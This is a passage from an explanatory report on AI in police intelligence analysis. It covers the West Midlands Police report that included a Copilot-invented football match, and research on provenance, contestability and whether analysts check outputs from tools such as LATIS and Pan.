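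MPs also asked about the West Ham match at that hearing. Guildford attributed it to "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January he told them that the force had found out what happened, that it did not use AI, and that the match had come from a Google search. He also told inspectors that nobody had used AI to prepare the report. Another interviewee contradicted him and called the match "an AI hallucination", meaning a false statement that a language model presents as fact.

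Guildford corrected himself in a letter to the MPs on 12 January, 80 days after the advisory group met to consider the report and 67 days after the game. He apologised and said he had honestly believed his earlier answer, based on advice he had received. The Home Affairs Committee accepts that he did not intentionally mislead it. It cites evidence suggesting that staff had used Copilot without authorisation and that nobody initially told him. But others in the force knew by 6 January, and MPs had asked him about AI five weeks before that. The MPs criticise his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

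These denials delayed the correction because only people inside the force could establish how the match got into the report. Anyone could check public results and see that West Ham and Maccabi had not played, but until the force traced the error, nobody outside could tell whether other claims had come from the same source.

The leak helped the challengers considerably. The report contained sensitive material that the police should have removed before giving the report to the group, and Cooke was especially concerned about how the force had handled this material. But outsiders did not need the sensitive parts to find the errors. The police could probably have given a list of past fixtures and an account of publicly documented disorder to Maccabi's supporters, or somebody acting for them, without endangering a source. As it was, the correction did not come through any procedure that the supporters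 could have used.

### Consequences up to September 2026

Westminster Brief reports that the Home Secretary told the Commons on 14 January that the force's misleading communications included Guildford's evidence about AI. She also said she had no confidence in him. Guildford announced his retirement two days later, and the police conduct watchdog opened an investigation on 19 January. Its director general said it would examine who prepared the report, how they obtained the information and what checks were in place, according to The Independent's *Retired chief constable referred to watchdog over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban*.

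By 26 August the IOPC had examined more than 600 pieces of evidence and was investigating five people. It sees an indication that three of them may have committed gross misconduct: Guildford, the senior officer who led the compilation of the report, and a staff member who researched intelligence for the match. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to help keep it out of briefings. Two other senior officers are under investigation for possible misconduct. The IOPC says disciplinary proceedings will not necessarily follow.

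The JC reported in January that Guildford's temporary successor, Scott Green, had stopped the force's use of Copilot "until further notice" and promised training. The suspension removes one source of invented facts, but it would not have prevented officers from confusing Paris with Amsterdam or mistaking one taxi incident for several.

The inspectorate published its final report on 4 September. Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026) summarises three recommendations on AI:

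- The College of Policing should update its guidance on intelligence management to cover AI.
- Chief constables should put robust quality checks around intelligence products and risk assessments that staff prepare with AI.
- New national guidance for safety advisory groups, due by the end of 2026, should tell event organisers and group members to declare any use of AI and always have a person verify what it produces.

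That guidance was already under revision. *Safety Advisory Groups (SAGs) update* (Crabb, 2026) lists the significant changes planned as of May. They include a process for escalating difficult cases and a requirement to declare political interests, but none concerns AI.

A duty to declare AI use would have helped in Birmingham. If the written report had marked the West Ham sentence as Copilot output, readers would have known to check it, and Guildford could have answered MPs correctly the first time. The demand for human verification is less useful as it stands, because at least two people, a researcher and a commander, had worked on the material, and senior officers had approved claims in it. The new guidance will have to specify who checks which claims, and against what.

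### Would one check have changed the outcome?

The quickest way to catch the invented match was to look it up in either club's results, which would have taken a minute or two. But someone would first have had to pick that sentence out of a long report as worth checking. A more dependable method is to have the author cite a source for every factual claim and a second person open each source. The match would have failed this check at once because no genuine record of it existed. The force's closest existing procedure was to send the whole report through its intelligence structure.

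Noticing that the London match was invented would probably not have saved the fans' tickets. It could not have affected the advice of 16 October, and by 24 October the report contained seven other inaccuracies, most of them more damaging to the fans. At best, a colleague who noticed the error would have become suspicious and checked the rest of the report.

An earlier check would have been more likely to change the result. If someone had compared the gold commander's letter of 10 October with the official Dutch reports, the force would have had to reconsider its view of Amsterdam before the group confirmed its advice. The UK Football Policing Unit's review called that view the "tipping point" for the ban. With an accurate account, the police might have returned to their original plan of letting away fans attend, perhaps keeping them apart from home fans and local people.

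They might have recommended the ban anyway. The threats from people in Birmingham were real, and Dutch police confirmed saying that they would never want Maccabi to play in Amsterdam again, though they were referring to the clashes between fans and locals, not only to the fans' behaviour. West Midlands Police also wanted to avoid a repeat of the serious disorder that followed a visit by Legia Warsaw supporters in 2023. Cooke suggests that the force might have kept more options open if it had been certain of extra government funding. A ban on these grounds would have been easier to contest fairly, because the supporters and the government could have argued about the actual risks and the cost of managing them.

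## Which design features let an analyst challenge and correct an output?

The West Midlands report did not show which sentence came from Copilot and which came from officers. Software can show where each sentence came from and let an analyst correct mistakes. Maoro and Geierhos (2025) built a prototype for this purpose at the University of the Bundeswehr in Munich. It reads police reports, draws a diagram of the people, places and objects in them, and lets the user change the results.

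### How the prototype reads a report

Maoro and Geierhos illustrate their method with a bank robbery by three members of a "rocker gang" in black caps. A man with a gun waits at the entrance, then goes to the counter and demands money. The text also describes "the criminal" as blue-eyed.

The software processes a report in four steps. First, a language model assigns the report one or more crime types: drugs, weapons, danger to life and limb (any violence against others) or "other".

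Second, another model marks spans, which are words or phrases that carry one kind of information. It marks places, organisations, references to people, objects, quantities and descriptive properties, while a rule-based program finds dates and times. In the robbery example, "gun" is an object, "blue-eyed" is a property and "the man" is a reference to a person.

Third, a model checks each pair of spans for five possible relationships. It might label the gun as belonging to the man and the man as being at the entrance. It also has to determine whether "the man" and "the criminal" are the same person. If it wrongly treats them as two people, an analyst could look for a gunman of unknown appearance and a separate, unarmed man with blue eyes.

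The fourth step, post-processing, adds outside information. If "yesterday" appears in a report published on a Monday, the software enters Sunday's date. It looks up place names in a mapping service and uses the city tagged in the report to choose between streets with the same name. It then merges all mentions of the same person or thing and draws the graph.

### How often it is right

The team started with 405,560 press reports that German police forces had published online. They labelled crime types by hand in 758 of them, and spans and relationships in 751. For each task, they set aside between 10% and 30% of the labelled reports for testing and trained models on the rest.

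They report F1 scores, which combine precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P+R), so a model scores well only if both are high. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

For crime types, the macro F1 was 0.83. Drugs scored 0.99, but "other", which includes theft, fraud and property damage, scored 0.66. Its recall was 0.55, so an analyst who filtered the reports by that label would miss nearly half of the relevant ones. Spans did slightly better on average, at 0.86. The weakest spans were those for descriptive properties. When the model marked a word as the start of a description, it was wrong 37% of the time.

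The results for relationships varied most.

| Relationship | Example | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts | There were three robbers | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Same entity | "The man" is "the criminal" | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Belongs to | The gun is the man's | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Stay | The man was at the entrance | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Contains | The gang includes the man | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

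Maoro and Geierhos report a macro F1 of 0.77 for this task. That average includes a sixth label, "no relationship", which scored 0.98 because most pairs of spans are unrelated. Without that label, the average is about 0.73.

"Stay" matters most to an investigator because it places a person somewhere at a particular time, but 44% of the "Stay" links the model proposed were wrong. By a rough estimate from the published counts and scores, the model would propose about 40 relationships for an average test report, of which 30 would be right and 10 wrong, and would miss another nine.

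In practice the results would probably be worse, because Maoro and Geierhos scored each step separately. To place a man at the entrance, the software has to mark the man, mark the entrance and then connect them. It recognised the first word of 91% of references to people and 76% of references to places, and found 54% of "stay" relationships. If these errors are independent and the 54% was measured on correctly marked spans, the full process would recover about 37% of such facts (0.91 × 0.76 × 0.54).

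However, the underlying models are small by current standards and the training sets were tiny. A newer language model might well do better. Maoro and Geierhos blame the weak scores mainly on a shortage of accurately labelled reports.

### What happens after a correction

An analyst can correct a crime type by switching its label on or off. This doesn't affect the other steps, because they work from the text itself.

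Correcting a span has more consequences because its label determines which relationships are possible. Suppose the software marks "counter" as an object instead of a place. Its rules allow a person to stay at a place but not at an object, so it never checks whether the man was at the counter. The analyst cannot draw that relationship by hand either until they change the label on "counter", because the interface accepts only the permitted combinations.

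That change creates a new version of the span labels. The old relationships belong to the old version, so the analyst has to request new predictions and check them. Any relationships the analyst had already corrected would presumably need correcting again. Maoro and Geierhos therefore advise users to finish checking the spans before starting on the relationships.

The work grows quickly with the length of the report, because a report with *s* spans has *s*(*s*−1)/2 possible pairs. Twenty spans give 190 pairs and 40 give 780, though the software discards pairs that break its rules before it makes any predictions. A report with 40 spans is probably ordinary, since the annotators applied about 43 labels to the average report.

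To find wrong relationships, the analyst can check only those that the software proposed, which the graph shows, rather than all 780 pairs. Missing relationships are much harder to find because the analyst has to read the original text and notice what the graph omits, which is much of the work the software was meant to save.

Correcting a fact in the prototype also doesn't correct copies of it elsewhere. An investigator decides which extracted facts to use and transfers them to the case by hand. If the analyst corrects the man's location on Tuesday, a briefing that a colleague copied from the graph on Monday will still be wrong. A working system would need to record where each fact was copied, so that somebody could correct the copies too.

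### Three debatable choices

Maoro and Geierhos decided not to include local explanations, which show which inputs drove a particular output. The software makes thousands of predictions for each report, and explaining them all would take a lot of computing power and could overwhelm the user. They also doubt that such explanations would help much with spans and relationships. It might be useful to know that the word "cannabis" decided the model's prediction of a crime type. It is less clear how a list of influential words would help someone understand why the model predicted that a man was at a counter.

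Maoro and Geierhos's interface shows a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each crime type instead of an explanation. An analyst will naturally read 0.9 as a 90% chance of being right, which is justified only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten predictions with that score are correct. Maoro and Geierhos report no test of this. They also mention scores only for crime types, although analysts have more need of a warning about relationships, the weakest part of the system. Leaving out explanations is reasonable for a tool that makes so many small predictions, but untested scores are a poor replacement for them.

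The prototype also lets users change an output without giving a reason. Maoro and Geierhos considered the challenge-and-justification procedure of Henin and Le Métayer, but decided that asking for evidence every time would make the software too slow to use. Omitting the reason is sensible when a user corrects a mislabelled counter, but riskier when an analyst deletes the only link that points away from a favoured suspect. The log would show the deletion but not the reason. The software could prompt for a reason only when a change affects a fact that somebody has used or plans to act on.

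The third choice concerns the people in the reports. Maoro and Geierhos say the requirements for affected people are "rather low" because the tool only organises text and makes no direct decision about anyone. They think a suspect would challenge the investigator's decision, not the software's. They also note that the reports contain no names and that a person has to assess the output before using it.

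This argument holds for the prototype but would not hold for a tool in real use. Maoro and Geierhos accept that investigators could later use the extracted information in a decision about someone. They suggest that counting the drugs a person was carrying "would allow an automated decision" about whether the amount broke the legal limit. If the software attributes another person's drugs to a man, he has an interest in correcting it, whether or not the law treats the output as a decision. They mention one way to protect him without showing him the file, which is to let a trusted outside body inspect the system and challenge its results.

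### What the prototype leaves untested

The press reports are a convenient source of text, but they differ from intelligence files. Police had edited them for the public and removed the names, so the team dropped named people from the training. Names matter a great deal to an intelligence analyst, including nicknames, misspellings and surnames shared by cousins. Press reports also mostly describe closed incidents, so they contain fewer of the rumours and unfinished enquiries that fill an intelligence database.

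Nobody outside the team took part in the design, and no investigator tried the finished software. The prototype shows that developers can build these controls and connect them to one another, but it gives no evidence that analysts would notice the 10 wrong relationships in an average report or correct them properly.

### Letting analysts see how a tool searched

Working analysts tried Pan, a system that answers typed questions about people, phones, vehicles and other records in an investigation. To build it, Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues (2021, *Developing conversational agents for use in criminal investigations*) interviewed four experienced analysts about memorable cases and worked out more than 600 questions those analysts had needed to answer. They then broke each question down into the details it supplied, its goal, what the analyst expected to find and the search it required. Pan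 answers new questions by combining these components.

An analyst needs to see the components to interpret an answer such as "No link found." When asked whether two people are connected, the software might look only for a direct link, such as a phone call between them, or it might follow a chain through other people and stop after a few steps. An analyst who does not know which search it ran could easily conclude that the two people have no connection at all.

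Pan can display a plain description of each part of its search, including the limits. It can also show other ways of interpreting the question. If none of them fits, the analyst can choose different components and create a new kind of question.

To test the descriptions, the team asked ten analysts from the police, the National Crime Agency, the military and the prison service to investigate a fictional case in which someone had sent a text message offering to buy a gun. The analysts had to suggest who owned the phone. All ten could see Pan's answers and a graph of the underlying data, but only five could see the descriptions of its searches. In *The Impact of System Transparency on Analytical Reasoning*, Hepenstal, Zhang and Wong (2023) analysed recordings of the same sessions in more detail.

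One analyst who could see the descriptions first assumed that if Pan found no path between a suspect and a company, none existed. The analyst changed strategy after reading that Pan searched only three steps out. Another analyst, who could not see the descriptions, thought Pan had returned every indirect link and so dismissed a key potential suspect.

The analysts with the descriptions made significantly fewer mistaken remarks about how Pan worked (p = 0.005) and had fewer gaps of over three minutes between questions (p = 0.009). They also made more remarks that showed they understood the system, but this result was weaker (p = 0.042) and would not remain significant after a standard correction for running five tests. The two groups did not differ significantly in how well they understood the case, and all ten analysts reached a plausible theory that the data supported.

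This evidence is thin because the experiment had only five people in each group and one scenario. The analysts also worked by video call and had to ask a researcher to operate the software. Still, they were professionals doing work close to their real job, which is rare in this field. The experiment suggests that describing a search helps people notice what the search left out. It did not test whether analysts would spot a false answer, because Pan's answers were accurate within their limits.

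Hepenstal (2023) says in *Designing a Transparent Conversational System for Intelligence Analysis* that a further study supported these findings and that Pan could be used at the National Crime Agency in future. The thesis is under embargo until February 2028, so outsiders cannot yet check the details.

### Tracing a claim and grading it

The analysts who used Pan also wanted to know where facts came from. One saw a link between a phone number and a woman called Susan, and asked whether it came from her call to the police, earlier call data or a previous investigation. Hepenstal and colleagues had built the graph so that users could click an item to find its source. Another analyst said that analysts may have to justify each step of their reasoning in court, and added, "so does a system".

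A provenance link lets the analyst compare a claim with its source passage. This exposes invented claims and many misreadings, but not false statements that the software copied accurately from the source. The comparison works only if the link leads to the original record. If it leads to an earlier summary, the analyst still has to check that summary against the record.

Secrecy makes this harder, because the original record may identify an informant. Fischer and colleagues observe more generally that solving one ethical problem in these systems often creates another, as when a privacy measure weakens accountability. One compromise would be to show users outside the intelligence unit only that a claim rests on a single report from an untested source, and to let an authorised colleague open the report for them.

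For *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, a study of AI in national security, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) interviewed people in British intelligence and government and ran an exercise with senior officials. They recommend that the main assessment should make sense to someone with no technical training, with details of the AI's performance and limitations available on request. Under their proposal, the intelligence staff who produce the assessment remain responsible for evaluating the AI's error rates. This keeps the briefing readable, but a busy official may never ask for the technical details, so the main assessment should include any serious weakness.

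A unit could add a category for AI output to the police grading scheme and base the grade on the tool's measured record. Each type of output should have its own grade, because accuracy can vary within a single tool. The German prototype was right about 97% of the quantities it linked but only 56% of the times and places it assigned to people. The output would also have to keep the original report's grade.

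Hughes and colleagues found that officials were more willing to trust AI output when other, interpretable sources supported it. Officials also had more confidence in AI's ability to identify events than to work out causes. Both reactions seem sensible, though the first depends on the other source being independent. If a tool extracts a van sighting from an officer's note, and the analyst then finds the same note in the file, the note doesn't corroborate the output because the output came from it.

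### Keeping old versions

A version log records what the software first produced, who changed it and what they changed it to. The prototype keeps several versions of the labels for each report and logs users' corrections. Maoro and Geierhos suggest using the logs to calculate how often people correct each type of prediction. If analysts delete half of all "stay" links, the supervisor has good reason not to rely on the rest.

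A low correction rate could mean that the software is accurate or that nobody is checking its outputs. A supervisor could find out which by having a second person review a random sample that includes outputs nobody changed.

The log also needs to record the software version. Pan learns from its users, so the same question could trigger a different search a month later. Fischer and colleagues raise a related concern that results from commercial investigation tools may not be reproducible after an update. A defence lawyer who challenges a link two years later may get a different result from the current software, and would then need the old output, the data it was based on and the settings at the time.

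### Offering alternatives, or no answer

Most tools put their best answer first and leave the analyst to accept or reject it. Maoro and Geierhos report Almada's suggestion that software should instead present several options and make the user choose one. This would force the analyst to apply some knowledge of the case and make it harder to settle on one theory too early.

For a burglary series, the software might offer three possible offenders and the possibility that different people committed the burglaries. Without that last option, the analyst has to pick a name even when nobody on the list is the right answer. The order of the options also matters, because a tired analyst could click on the first name every time, and these automatic choices would look considered in the log.

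Abstention means that the software gives no answer when its confidence falls below a set level. Suppose a tool proposes 100 links and 70 are right. If it withheld the 40 with the lowest confidence and 54 of the remaining 60 were right, precision would rise from 70% to 90%, but 16 correct links would also be withheld. The analyst should therefore be able to see the withheld items, perhaps in a separate list marked as unresolved.

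Abstention depends on good confidence scores. A model that assigns high confidence to a wrong answer will not abstain, and a model may withhold unusual cases that an investigator would find especially interesting. The wording also matters, because a bare "No link found" could mean that the system found no link within three steps, that records are missing, or that it did not understand the question, and each calls for a different response from the analyst.

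### Setting out the argument

Computational argumentation lets software track objections. Each claim is an argument, and the user records which arguments attack which others. Under a common rule, the software accepts an argument if nothing attacks it or if every argument attacking it has been defeated.

In the invented case of Daniel Marsh, the roofer linked to a series of burglaries, the exchange might look like this:

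- **A.** Marsh was near the third burglary, because a witness saw his van there.
- **B.** He had already sold the van. This attacks A.
- **C.** The vehicle register still listed him as its keeper. This attacks B.
- **D.** A dated receipt shows the sale, and the register was out of date. This attacks C.

Nothing attacks D, so the software accepts it and rejects C. That restores B, which defeats A, so the sighting no longer supports the link to the third burglary. If an officer later shows that the receipt is forged, they can add that as an attack on D, which reverses the result. A reviewer can see which fact the conclusion depends on.

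The software cannot determine whether the receipt is genuine or supply an objection that nobody has entered. Because Marsh does not know about the link, someone in the unit has to look for arguments on his behalf. That takes time, so the method suits only the few conclusions that could lead to action against a person.

Fischer and colleagues recommend that intelligence software support what-if exploration, in which the analyst removes one item, such as a van sighting, and sees whether the conclusion changes. They also suggest nudges, small prompts in the interface that remind analysts of possible bias. A prompt could appear when a conclusion about someone depends on a single report, although people tend to dismiss messages that appear too often.

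### Language-model assistants

The German prototype has one advantage over the assistants that police forces began to adopt in 2025 and 2026. Its models label words that are already in a report, so every labelled span has a source passage. They can mislabel the passage, but they cannot add a football match that the report never mentions. An assistant that writes a summary produces new sentences, so the developer has to add a way to link each one to a source.

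Mark43 says its BriefAI product links to sources, which is a provenance feature, and flags gaps, which is a limited form of abstention. This is the company's own description, not an independent test. A link can lead to a real document that does not support the sentence citing it, and seeing a link may make the reader less likely to check the source.

Police could test such a product fairly cheaply before they rely on it. One reviewer would take a sample of summaries, open every link and measure precision as the share of sentences that the linked passages fully support. A second reviewer, who had read only the original files, would list the important facts each summary should contain. Recall would be the share of those facts that the summaries include. The planned PoliceAI pilots would be a good opportunity to run this test.

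Corrections also work differently in generated text. When an analyst changes a span in the prototype, the software can identify which relationships depended on it. When an analyst corrects a surname in a summary, the assistant may already have used the wrong surname in a search, a timeline and its description of another person. Generating the summary again may fix these mistakes but may also change sentences the analyst had already checked. A safer design would highlight every change and keep the approved version until someone has reviewed the new one.

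### Which feature catches which error

| Feature | Error it can expose | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the source passage | An invented or misread claim | A false statement that the tool copied correctly, or an omitted fact |
| Grade for each type of output | A weak inference that looks as solid as a sighting | A rare mistake by a tool with a good record |
| Editable labels and relationships | A wrong person, place or connection in the graph | A connection that the graph leaves out |
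| Version log | The point at which an error entered, and who changed what | The reason for a change, if nobody recorded it |
| Confidence score | A prediction that the model itself treats as doubtful | A confident mistake |
| Local explanation | A result that depends on an irrelevant input | A relevant input that is false |
| Description of the search | A "no result" caused by a narrow search | Wrong or missing data in the records searched |
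| Choice among alternatives | A misread question, or a theory adopted too early | The right answer, if it is not on the list |
| Abstention | A question that the tool has too little information to answer | A wrong answer above the confidence cut-off |
| What-if exploration | A conclusion that depends on one doubtful item | Several items that share the same hidden flaw |
| Computational argumentation | A conclusion that survives after its support has gone | An objection that nobody entered |

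## Do analysts check what the tool tells them?

Most of the evidence on whether analysts check an AI tool's output comes from interviews and surveys, because researchers have rarely watched analysts use one. The main exception is a study of LATIS, a crime-linkage tool that a university team developed with the National Crime Agency (NCA), which leads the UK's work against organised crime. In *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage*, Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) recorded where six NCA analysts looked and what they clicked while using the tool on real cases.

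### How LATIS proposes a link

The NCA's Serious Crime Analysis Section tries to identify serious sexual offences committed by the same person. The UK database of serious sexual offences by strangers covers about 37,000 cases. Many offenders leave no forensic evidence, so the analysts compare behaviour. An analyst starts from one crime, called the index offence, lists the behaviour the offender might repeat, and searches for other crimes with the same features. The behaviour has to be distinctive as well as consistent, as with the patio doors in the Daniel Marsh case.

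Searching by hand is slow, exposes analysts to disturbing material and can miss links. LATIS gives other crimes in the database a probability of being linked to the index offence and ranks them from most to least likely. Five coloured cells beside each probability represent the features used in the prediction: similarity of method, distance between the places, time between the offences, difference in time of day, and difference in the victims' ages. A deeper colour means that the feature contributed more to the score.

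The analyst can also open a behavioural matrix, a grid with a row for each crime and a column for each recorded behaviour. It usually has several dozen columns and sometimes over a hundred. A coloured cell means the behaviour was present. Analysts made these grids by hand long before LATIS, and the matrix contains no AI predictions, so they can use it to check the ranking.

The matrix does not depend on the model, but it presumably uses the same data. If someone coded a behaviour wrongly when entering the crime, the mistake could affect both the score and the matrix, and the analyst would have to go back to the case file to find it.

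### Sixteen sessions with real cases

Three analysts and three senior analysts volunteered. They attended an online workshop about the tool and then used it at their own secure workplace on up to three crime series they did not already know. Four completed all three and two completed only the first two, for a total of 16 sessions. Sessions typically took 75 to 120 minutes.

LATIS can produce lists with millions of rows, but the researchers showed only the top 20 crimes, because analysts said they normally look at a subset of the highest-ranked ones. An eye-tracker recorded where the analysts looked on the screen, and the software logged each time they opened the matrix. Two researchers took notes, and the analysts filled in three questionnaires after each session.

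The analysts looked most often at the case reference number, which they needed to find a crime in their other databases. Woodhams and colleagues take this as a sign that analysts used the list as a starting point and looked up the details elsewhere. That is probably right, although people also look repeatedly at a long number when copying it.

Distance and similarity of method came next, and the analysts looked at the other three features much less. They stopped reading the probabilities some way down the list but continued to look at distance and method for lower-ranked crimes, so they were apparently not relying on the score alone. However, these two features also contributed most to the scores and so tended to have the deepest colours. The eye-tracking cannot show whether analysts looked at them because they judged them important or because the colour drew their attention.

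The log of the matrix is better evidence of checking. The analysts opened it 279 times, 260 of them with a single crime selected to compare with the index offence. In 12 of the 16 sessions they opened it at least ten times. Adding up the published figures for each person shows how much they differed.

| Analyst | Sessions | Times opened | Total minutes open |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 3 | 63 | 44 |
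| P2 | 3 | 61 | 20 |
| P3 | 3 | 73 | 227 |
| P4 | 3 | 6 | 47 |
| P5 | 2 | 20 | 15 |
| P6 | 2 | 56 | 200 |

Two of the six analysts account for 77% of the time the matrix was open. P4 opened it four times in the first session and once in each of the other two, for 19 seconds and 11 seconds. P4 may have stopped checking, or may have checked in another database, which neither the eye-tracker nor the mouse log covered. The time the matrix was open is also only a rough measure of attention. P6 had it open for 129 minutes in one session, longer than a session usually lasted, and probably left it open while working on something else.

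Woodhams and colleagues report that the average length of an opening fell from 2.5 minutes in the first session to 1.6 in the third. They attribute this to a simpler case and growing familiarity with the tool. But P6, one of the two heaviest users, did not take part in the third session. Of the four analysts who did, two had longer openings on average and two had shorter ones. The figures therefore don't show whether analysts in general check less as they get used to LATIS.

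Questionnaire responses were positive overall. Analysts rated the tool highest for ease of use and ease of learning. Their ratings of its usefulness were mixed, and they disagreed particularly about whether it made them more productive. Woodhams and colleagues conclude that the tool needs more work before wider use. Their finding that analysts valued the explanations is weakly supported, since it comes largely from three favourable comments, each made by one participant.

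### The analysts found a fault in the tool

LATIS also has a radar plot, a five-spoke chart that compares the index offence with selected crimes on the same five features. During the study, participants pointed out that the chart was showing wrong data. The algorithm that calculated the values was faulty. The researchers discarded all results about the chart and left the repair for later work.

This is a real, unplanned case of analysts contesting an intelligence output. They questioned what the software showed, and the people responsible accepted the objection and withdrew the chart from the evaluation. Woodhams and colleagues do not describe how the analysts noticed the problem. They may have seen that the chart disagreed with the ranked list or the case records, which described the same crimes. The conditions for raising an objection were unusually favourable. Researchers who wanted criticism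 of the tool were in the room, and no analyst had yet used the chart to brief anyone.

A detection rate can't be inferred from this, because the study doesn't report how many analysts noticed the fault, how many sessions passed before somebody mentioned it, or whether anyone used the wrong values in the meantime. The fault had also persisted through the tool's development and reached analysts working with real crimes.

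Other criticisms had less effect. One participant wanted to remove features from the ranked list that seemed irrelevant to a particular case. This was in effect a challenge to the model's inference, but the researchers recorded it as a suggestion about the display. Several participants also commented on the underlying algorithm, but the researchers excluded these comments because the study was about usability. Those comments might have been the most valuable feedback for understanding contestability.

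Three participants asked for a way to hide columns of the matrix that did not interest them. This would make a grid of a hundred columns much easier to read, but an analyst who already believes in a link could also hide the behaviours that don't match. A safer version would still show how many mismatches the hidden columns contain.

### Would they have caught a wrong link?

The study measured how analysts used LATIS, not whether they reached the right answer. The analysts could have opened the matrix 279 times and still accepted bad links or rejected good ones. The study also had no comparison group working without the tool.

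Every list contained at least one crime that really was linked to the index offence. Nobody told the analysts or the researchers in the room, so this didn't give the answer away. But the study therefore never tested the most dangerous situation, in which all 20 candidates are wrong and the analyst has to reject the whole list. It also didn't test what happens when the true link is ranked 400th. The matrix wouldn't help the analyst find that link, because the analyst can open it only for crimes on the screen.

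The six participants were volunteers from one specialist unit, and they knew that two researchers were watching and a camera was recording. They had over an hour for 20 crimes. An analyst in an ordinary police force, with less training and a tight deadline, might well check less. The NCA helped fund the research, and the authors include two of its staff and people who developed the tool. These are reasons for an outside team to repeat the study with known errors in the lists, though they don't make the click counts wrong.

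### When the advice contradicts the officer

*Just like I thought*, a survey experiment by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen in the Netherlands, varied whether AI advice fitted what police officers already thought. The 124 officers it recruited had experience of street-level work, which is a different job from intelligence analysis. They read up to three short scenarios (a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing) and, in each, chose between two places to wait for the fleeing suspects. A mock AI system recommended one of the two places.

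The researchers had asked other officers beforehand which place their experience would favour. In the cash-machine case, they favoured a spot near the motorway, because robbers of this kind usually escape in fast cars. The system randomly recommended either the expected place or the unexpected one to each participant. In half of the conditions, it also gave a one-sentence explanation, for example that robbery suspects often flee by motorway. The participating officers then rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7.

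| Recommendation | Average trust without explanation | Average trust with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Against the officers' expected judgement | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| In line with it | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Across 294 completed scenarios, officers trusted the AI's advice more when it matched their professional judgement than when it contradicted it (p = 0.003). The explanations made no statistically significant difference (p = 0.33). Selten and colleagues see this as confirmation bias and conclude that officers do not blindly follow AI. They add that officers are unlikely to correct a system that makes the same mistakes they do.

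The result is weaker than that summary suggests. The gap in trust is about 0.4 of a point on a seven-point scale, and officers rated even the unwelcome advice above the midpoint. One of the groups that received welcome advice also trusted technology more in general, which could explain part of the gap.

In a separate analysis, Selten and colleagues found that officers who trusted the advice more were more likely to follow it. Their published figures imply that officers followed the advice about 58% of the time overall, and that a 0.4-point gap in trust would change that by only about two percentage points. Whether the advice matched the officers' own judgement may also have affected their choices directly, but the paper does not report how often they followed advice that matched and advice that didn't. Those rates would have been the most direct measure of selective adherence, which means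 following algorithmic advice when it fits one's prior view and ignoring it when it doesn't.

The experiment also had no right answer, so an officer who rejected the advice might have been correcting an error or making one. *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet* describes the goal in policing as appropriate reliance, which means neither stubbornly rejecting AI recommendations nor complacently accepting them. Measuring that requires cases where the researchers know whether the advice was good. Some controlled experiments do this, mostly with people outside intelligence work.

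It is not very surprising that the explanations failed. An officer already knows that robbers use motorways, and that explanation contains nothing to look up. The coloured cells in LATIS at least point to something an analyst can verify, such as the distance between two crimes.

### What police users ask for

Nowack, Alrajeh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement*, interviewed 12 criminal investigators from three teams in a British law enforcement agency. The agency was planning an AI tool to reduce the amount of distressing material investigators had to review. Interviews lasted up to 90 minutes. The agency did not allow recordings, so the researchers worked from notes. They extracted 827 separate requirements. Several of the researchers also worked on the LATIS study, so the two studies are not fully independent.

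The investigators expected to check the tool's output. One said they could not pass on a result without being certain of it, and another complained that an existing tool produced many false positives. They wanted each output to come with a short report explaining the result and identifying the key items to review, and some thought a confidence score would help. One would rather the tool flagged uncertain results.

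One investigator was happy to explain why they had changed an output, and another was willing to spend time on feedback to improve the tool. Some users may therefore be willing to give reasons, which the German developers decided not to ask for. Two people out of 12 are too few to be sure, and it is easier to promise explanations in an interview than to write them repeatedly at work. But a box for reasons would be worth testing before ruling it out.

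When the researchers asked which quality mattered most, participants in two of the interviews put ease of use first. *Requirements and Attitudes towards Explainable AI in Law Enforcement* (Herrewijnen, Loerakker and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar preference from interviews with Dutch police employees who use a text classifier, software that sorts documents into categories. These users cared more about whether an explanation was usable and useful than about whether it made the model interpretable. Herrewijnen and colleagues also warn that users often misunderstand explanations that are too technical or abstract.

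This preference makes sense for someone with many documents to sort. A user checking whether a document is in the right category needs to see the passage that decided it, but doesn't need to know how the model weighs words. However, users may like an explanation that helps them finish sooner and never find out that it also made them more likely to miss errors. A developer who relies on satisfaction ratings could therefore choose the wrong design.

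Interviewees from UK policing and its technology suppliers also thought that police could meet a government standard for publishing details of algorithms, and that forces would learn from one another. They worried, though, that readers would misunderstand the dangers. Published details could help an analyst judge a tool in general, but not check a particular doubtful link in the tool's list.

### What prompts a check

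Analysts seem to check most readily when checking is already part of their job and the evidence is easy to get to. The LATIS users had compared crimes in a matrix for years, and the tool saved them the work of building one. They were also used to treating a possible link as unconfirmed. In West Midlands Police, by contrast, a sentence about a past football match looked like background information, and looking it up wasn't part of anyone's routine. A unit that buys a tool for a new task can't assume that its staff will already be in the habit of making the checks it needs.

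Disagreement between two sources probably also prompts analysts to check. An analyst who sees a high score beside a nearly empty row in the matrix has an obvious reason to look again. The Dutch experiment suggests that output that contradicts the user's expectations also lowers trust slightly. Analysts are least likely to check output that looks plausible, agrees with the other displays and supports what they already suspect. In the Daniel Marsh case, an analyst who remembered Marsh's old convictions might never think to ask who owned the van.

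Analysts need to check the tool's outputs even when nobody doubts them. Before acting on any link between two crimes, a unit could ask a second analyst to compare the original records without seeing the tool's score or the first analyst's view.

The NCA could test fairly easily whether its analysts' checks work. It could use solved cases they have not seen to prepare some lists with a true link, some with none, and some with a deliberate error in a highly ranked crime. If the analysts opened the matrix just as often but accepted the false links, the unit would know it needed a better check.

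## Does human review improve decisions in controlled experiments?

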